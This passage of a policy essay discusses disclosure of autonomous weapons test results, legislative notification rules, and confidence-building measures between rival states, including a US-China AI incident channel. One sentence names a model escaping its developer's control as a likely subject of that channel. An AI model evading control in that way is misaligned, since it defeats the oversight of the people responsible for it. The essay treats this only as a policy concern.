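Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their critical force. He was criticizing the Pentagon, but his point also weakens the case for removing the reports, since a report too bland to help Congress is probably of little use to an enemy. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, went further and called the secrecy proof that the weapons are "garbage". The secrecy doesn't prove this, because officials have reasons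 to hide the limitations of good weapons as well as bad ones. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether the weapons are good or bad.

The department had less drastic choices. As Christie pointed out, the law already allows a classified version beside the public one. Officials could delay a sensitive passage until engineers had repaired the fault, or describe conditions more broadly. They could also check each draft against earlier editions and budget papers for combinations that give too much away. For the fictional recogniser, the public entry might read:

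> Testers found that the system often fails in one common environment. The Army has told crews not to rely on it there and has paid for a repair, which testers will assess next year. The classified annex gives the conditions and failure rates.

A legislator who read this would know that there was a serious problem, that crews had been warned and that somebody was responsible for fixing it. They could ask to see the annex. An enemy would learn that a weakness existed but would have to work out which environment it affected. The wording could still reveal the environment if next year's budget included a line for "600 additional winter flights", so whoever edits the report has to see the budget as well.

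### Germany and Australia

Other democracies publish less about how their weapons perform, and two of them have had similar arguments about aggregation. Germany's defence ministry reports to parliament on how many of its main aircraft, ships and vehicles are fit for use. The report was public until March 2019, when Germany's top general classified the new edition. He argued that the overall picture had become specific enough to harm the country's security if outsiders saw it. Opposition politicians suspected that the report was classified because the figures were embarrassing. The ministry later resumed publishing a report with averages for broad groups of equipment, but kept the details for individual types secret.

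That compromise gives the public a rough idea of whether the armed forces are improving. It reveals little about autonomy, because readiness measures whether a machine can operate, not whether its software makes good decisions. A drone that flies perfectly but labels farm lorries as armoured vehicles still counts as ready. The ministry's separate public report on major purchases covers the cost and schedule of projects such as the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone, but not how recognition software performs in tests.

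Australia's national auditor publishes an annual review of major defence purchases. The defence department supplies a data sheet for each project, and the auditor checks much of it. In recent editions the department has withheld some schedule information on security grounds, and the auditor has told parliament that this reduces transparency. The auditor at least tells readers that information is missing, whereas people who have never heard of the annual reports can no longer learn from the Pentagon's website that anything is missing.

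Australian public documents also deal mainly with cost and delay, and largely omit test results on autonomous functions. Australia is buying the Triton, and an Australian legislator could probably learn more about its untested configurations from the American testing office than from any public Australian document. The removal of the American reports therefore also affects allied parliaments, although none had a right to the information.

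All three countries could publish a few facts about each autonomous system without helping an enemy much. These might include whether independent testers had examined it, whether troops received it before testing was complete, how many serious limitations remained unresolved, and whether its operators had been told about them. Officials could lower the number of unresolved limitations by merging several faults into one entry, so that figure would need some care.

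### Telling legislators that a review took place

Some information is too sensitive even for a carefully edited public report. For such cases, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule covering offensive cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving it. The government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of such a weapon.

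The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the system and who commanded it, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would not receive the underlying evidence. It would later publish a finding with the secret parts removed.

A government could send a reassuring notice after a worthless review, so Malik and colleagues would let the committee question the review's technical staff in closed session. A false paragraph takes minutes to write, but several people would struggle to keep up a false story through repeated questioning. This is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight, and they concede that earlier research predicts legislators will neglect such laborious work. They hope a dated notice will make the task small enough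 for a committee to do.

They then examined whether six existing committees could receive these notices. Five have some legal access to secret material, but the laws that grant it often exclude current operations, which the notices would describe.

| Country | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Britain | The committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
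| Australia | The law excludes particular operations altogether |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the instructions behind them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The committee has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States | Intelligence committees could receive notices about covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |

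Only the American committees could receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. The authors coded the laws themselves and checked their work by having a language model code the same laws in three separate runs. The runs matched the authors' coding on just 53% of individual entries, but they also showed one country in six qualifying.

Malik and colleagues base their proposed reform on Canada's rules, under which a minister can keep a committee away from a current operation but has to give reasons and can do so only until the operation ends. They would also require notification at the start of the operation. The change might be fairly small in the United States, because the Pentagon already has to report certain sensitive military operations within 48 hours, although it briefs Congress on cyber operations only once a quarter.

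Malik and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. Governments will say that notices endanger secrets, and they reply that a notice contains only conclusions. Governments may also become reluctant to use AI for defence, so the proposal covers only offensive systems that could harm civilian infrastructure. They worry most about the third objection, that if the duty begins when officials formally establish who is in command, officials can avoid it by never doing so. They call this a real vulnerability and say that the law would have to attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

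The proposal does not cover drones or test results, but officials could use a similar notice to tell a committee that they had reviewed a weapon's known limitations before troops used it. This would be a much weaker disclosure than the testing office's reports. For the recogniser, officials could truthfully confirm that they had done the review and that the system met its requirement, since it failed in only 2% of runs. The committee would learn about the snow only by questioning the testers, and it would need at least one adviser who knew to ask how the failures were distributed across terrain types.

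## Sharing safety information with rival states

A rival state that meets an autonomous weapon at sea or on a border can only watch what the weapon does, whereas a legislature can question its own army's testers. If the weapon malfunctions, the rival's officers may have minutes to decide whether it was a deliberate attack.

### Accidents that look like attacks

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near Mian Channu and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a hotline connects their militaries, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India publicly admitted the mistake on 11 March, a day after Pakistan announced the incident, and blamed a technical malfunction. In August, after an inquiry, India dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

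That missile was not autonomous. Autonomous weapons create a further doubt, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). If such a weapon fires on another country's forces, those forces can't tell whether the owner's government meant to send a signal, or whether the software malfunctioned or followed its programming in a situation nobody had foreseen. The owner may also have lost contact with the weapon and be unable to recall it. Warning the other side might then be the only quick way to prevent more shooting.

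Advisory software can cause similar trouble. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), which relays a CNN report, American special operations analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If troops had boarded the ship, Chinese officials might well have seen the false report as a pretext and dismissed an apology blaming the chatbot as another excuse.

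States also have reason to care how well their rivals test. If a country's badly tested patrol boats malfunction, they can endanger other navies nearby as well as its own. Horowitz and Scharre fear that governments will cut testing short because they expect others to field weapons first, and that each will give the others reason to expect this.

These arguments don't justify telling a rival everything. An army that told its enemy about the recogniser's failure over snow would endanger its own troops and prevent few accidental clashes. Disclosure makes more sense for the imagined border weapon that mistakes warning shots for an attack, because a rival that knows about this failure can avoid triggering it. The rival could also provoke the weapon deliberately, but it would then be starting the fight itself.

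### Rules between rival navies

Governments call steps such as sharing safety information with rivals confidence-building measures. These measures also include notices, hotlines, visits by observers and rules for how forces behave near each other, and they are meant to prevent a war that neither side wants. They differ from arms control, in which states agree to give up a weapon or a way of using it. Arms control depends heavily on checking that others comply, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, and a foreign inspector can't see a weapon's software from outside. Notices and rules of behaviour depend less on such checks.

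The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but their navies still harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect that day. The State Department published it as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

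The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required captains to obey the international rules against collisions and to stay well clear of the other side's ships. Ships shadowing a foreign fleet had to stay far enough away not to hinder it. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots also had to avoid mock attacks. Each side had to warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their officers met every year to review complaints. A 1973 protocol extended the protection to civilian ships.

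Neither navy had to reveal how well its weapons worked. Compliance was easy to check, because a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at the bridge. The annual meetings also let officers argue about seamanship in private, where they had less need to save face.

Serious incidents at sea became less common after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, though other changes in relations between the two countries may have helped. In February 1988, two Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, which rules for safe sailing could not settle.

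Later agreements have had mixed results. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued after the two countries signed agreements in 1998 and 2014. India and China had border agreements but fought in the Himalayas in 2020. Both sides generally kept to their rule against firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

A government that receives a notice may also fail to pass it on to the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin.

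### Locks for other countries' warheads

Sharing a safety technology with a rival is harder than sending it a notice. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when the United States has shared nuclear safety technologies. The best-known of these technologies is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a warhead.

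| Country | What the United States shared | What it held back, and why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of coded locks, which an official described in a public speech in December 1962 | The design, which it kept secret |
| Russia, 1990s | Protective containers and armoured blankets for moving warheads, and years of joint work between weapons laboratories | Details of warhead design, which both countries kept secret |
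| China, 1990s | Some laboratory exchanges on guarding nuclear material, which broke down after spying allegations | Help with locks, for fear of revealing how American warheads work |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training and equipment worth about $100 million by 2007 | The locks, because of legal limits and Pakistani fears of a hidden off switch |

The United States had good reason to want all four arsenals safe, so its interest in safety alone can't explain the differences. Ding argues that the technology itself matters. A speech can convey a simple idea, and the Soviet Union could work out the engineering for itself. More complicated safeguards depend on practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, often for years. That requires trust, and the exchanges with China lost political support when American officials came to suspect spying.

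The Soviet Union did fit locks to its own weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the American hint contributed. Four cases involving one supplier are also a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the technology. The Russian work, for example, began when Russia was short of money and the Soviet collapse had made its arsenal an urgent worry. Even so, Ding's distinction is a useful guide to what a state could pass to a rival. One sentence is enough to explain that a boat should be designed to stop when it loses contact, but learning to estimate how often a retrained recogniser will fail in conditions nobody has flown in takes data, simulators and a good deal of practice.

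The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether a safety measure also improves the weapon. A lock does not make a warhead more destructive, but a target-recognition system that makes fewer mistakes is a better weapon. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) urges nuclear states to consider being more open about their safety, security and reliability mechanisms. A government could follow that advice for warheads and still reasonably hesitate to be more open about target recognition.

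### What the proposals would disclose

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near foreign forces. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and their officers could use a hotline when an incident occurred.

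One possible rule is that an autonomous vessel fires only if somebody fires on it first. If every country adopted this rule, no autonomous vessel would fire first. A country could also announce the rule without waiting for others to agree. Foreign crews could check compliance by watching what a vessel does, even though they can't read its code.

Rival states can't see everything, however. A boat that has kept its distance for a year may have had a human at the controls, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. The rule about returning fire is especially hard to check because it matters only once somebody has fired. The rule also depends on both machines recognising an attack correctly. A machine that mistakes a warning shot for an attack can follow the rule and still start a battle, so its owner would have to disclose the risk of that mistake along with the rule.

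A rival could exploit the restraint as well. A crew that knows an unmanned boat won't fire first can jam it, block it or tow it away. In December 2016, a Chinese navy vessel seized an unarmed American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. States may also abandon a rule that puts them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, the rules for stopping merchant ships required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

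Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suggested that it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) looks at measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific and notes that most militaries have little experience operating such systems.

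The 2023 workshop that Shoker and colleagues describe dealt with large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Besides crisis hotlines, its participants suggested that governments or companies share information about incidents, system cards, datasets and evaluations. They argued that safety and performance are separate enough for rivals to cooperate on safety without revealing advances in performance. This argument holds fairly well for a chatbot, since training it to refuse to explain bomb-building does not make it better at physics. It holds less well for a recogniser, whose safety depends largely on how accurately it identifies objects.

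Puscas's UNIDIR study lists types of measures that states could choose from, including information exchange, rather than proposing a draft agreement. States could start by exchanging their policies on autonomous weapons and descriptions of how they test these weapons. This would be the least risky of the measures below, but also the least informative about any particular weapon.

| Measure | What a state would disclose | How a rival could check it | What a rival could exploit |
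| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Rules of behaviour and some deployments | Watch the machines from ships, aircraft and satellites | Knowledge of when a machine will hold its fire, and where it is |
| Lights, paint or radio signals that mark autonomous systems | Roughly how much a machine does without a person | Very difficult, since a signal is easy to fake | The chance to single out machines with nobody watching over them |
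| Incident reports | What happened, where, and whether anyone ordered it | Compare the report with its own radar tracks, video and wreckage | Conditions that make the system fail, if the report includes the cause |
| System cards | Intended uses, test results and known limitations | Repeat the tests, if it can get the model | The list of conditions that nobody tested |
| Exchange of policies and test methods | Who approves a weapon, and how testers examine it | Ask for examples, or compare the account with public documents | Ideas for improving its own weapons |

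System cards look least suitable for exchange between rival states. A rival can't repeat the tests without the model, so it would have to take the favourable results on trust, and it could use the unfavourable ones to find weaknesses to attack. A card for a widely available civilian model reveals much less, because the rival can already download the model and test it.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

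The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. About 60 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to test military AI rigorously and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration. The declaration is not legally binding and doesn't require anyone to report a failure.

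A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost the support of China and the United States. Both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to support the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to endorse the text from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed that text, which asked states to share information about their oversight of military AI where national security allowed.

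The UN talks on autonomous weapons include the main military powers, but they work by consensus, so any of those powers can block a decision. States failed to agree on treaty negotiations in November, and the experts are now due to finish their text in 2028. A rule on telling other states about accidents might attract less opposition than a ban, but it is not guaranteed to be in the text.

The United States and China took the most direct step. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 to open government talks on AI, as Lawfare noted, and Trump and Xi went further during Xi's state visit in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announcement used almost the same words, but replaced "AI" with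 "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions.

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still under development. It was to cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and the two governments also planned to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing them. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the governments had not settled who decides whether something seriously threatens national security, and China did not want one side to set the threshold alone.

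The channel may not cover weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American work on it, and its likely subjects are advanced models, such as one that escapes its developer's control. The Chinese text mentions separately that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, either arrangement could apply, and each office could assume that the other was reporting it. The governments could avoid this by each naming one duty officer to take every report and pass it on.

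### False reports and spying

A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary. A government could also use the hotline to lie, calling a deliberate attack an accident so that it can see how the victim responds without risking retaliation.

Suppose an autonomous boat fires on a foreign ship, and the ship's government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. The boat's owner then sends a message saying it was. If the owner would send that message after 95% of real accidents but also after half of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only to about 32%. Now suppose the owner also withdraws every boat of the same type in view of the other side. An owner might do that after 80% of real accidents but only 5%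 of attacks, because an attacker would want to keep its boats in place. Seeing the withdrawal would by itself raise the chance from 20% to 80%.

The numbers are invented, but they give some reason to tie a notice to something visible and hard to fake. Repeated use can also build trust, since a navy that has received ten accurate reports about minor collisions has a reason to believe the next one. A government caught lying would lose that trust, but the loss would matter much less to a government that had decided to start a war.

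The first report may also be wrong by honest mistake. India's initial explanation pointed to a malfunction, while its inquiry blamed people. A notice should therefore give the location, the intention and what the machine will do next, and leave the cause for later. For a patrol boat, it might read:

> At 04.10 UTC one of our unmanned boats fired on your ship at the position below. Nobody ordered it to fire. We are withdrawing our other boats but have lost contact with two of them. They may fire on anything that comes within two kilometres, and will run out of fuel by 09.00. Please keep clear.

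The notice reveals the lost contact and the distance at which the boats react. A rival could exploit these weaknesses for about five hours, and had probably already learned most of this from its own radar. The notice doesn't identify the software, the sensor or the conditions that led to the mistake. A partner country would need those details, but testers can work on them privately.

Regular talks give more opportunity for spying than a notice does. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that report too, and presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States. Both governments can still gain from the talks, but each will send people who are practised at revealing little. The risk of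 spying also limits cooperation. By Ding's account, complicated safeguards need close contact between engineers, which is what security officials most want to prevent.

Written test methods are easier to control because testers can explain how many trials they require, or how they check simulations against live runs, without describing any weapon's results. The objection that sharing these methods would improve a rival's weapons is harder to answer. Horowitz and Scharre leave it as a trade-off between facing a rival with reliable weapons and facing one with accident-prone weapons.

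Whether to share safety information with a rival may depend on the kind of mistake it would help prevent. If a rival's recogniser misses tanks, the tank crews benefit. If it mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the resulting attack could kill the crew and start a crisis. General advice on testing recognisers would help the rival reduce both errors. Advice on testing whether a weapon obeys a recall order, stops when it loses contact or holds its fire when a target's identity is uncertain would mainly reduce the danger of an accidental clash. A government could publish those tests while keeping its winter footage and failure rates secret.
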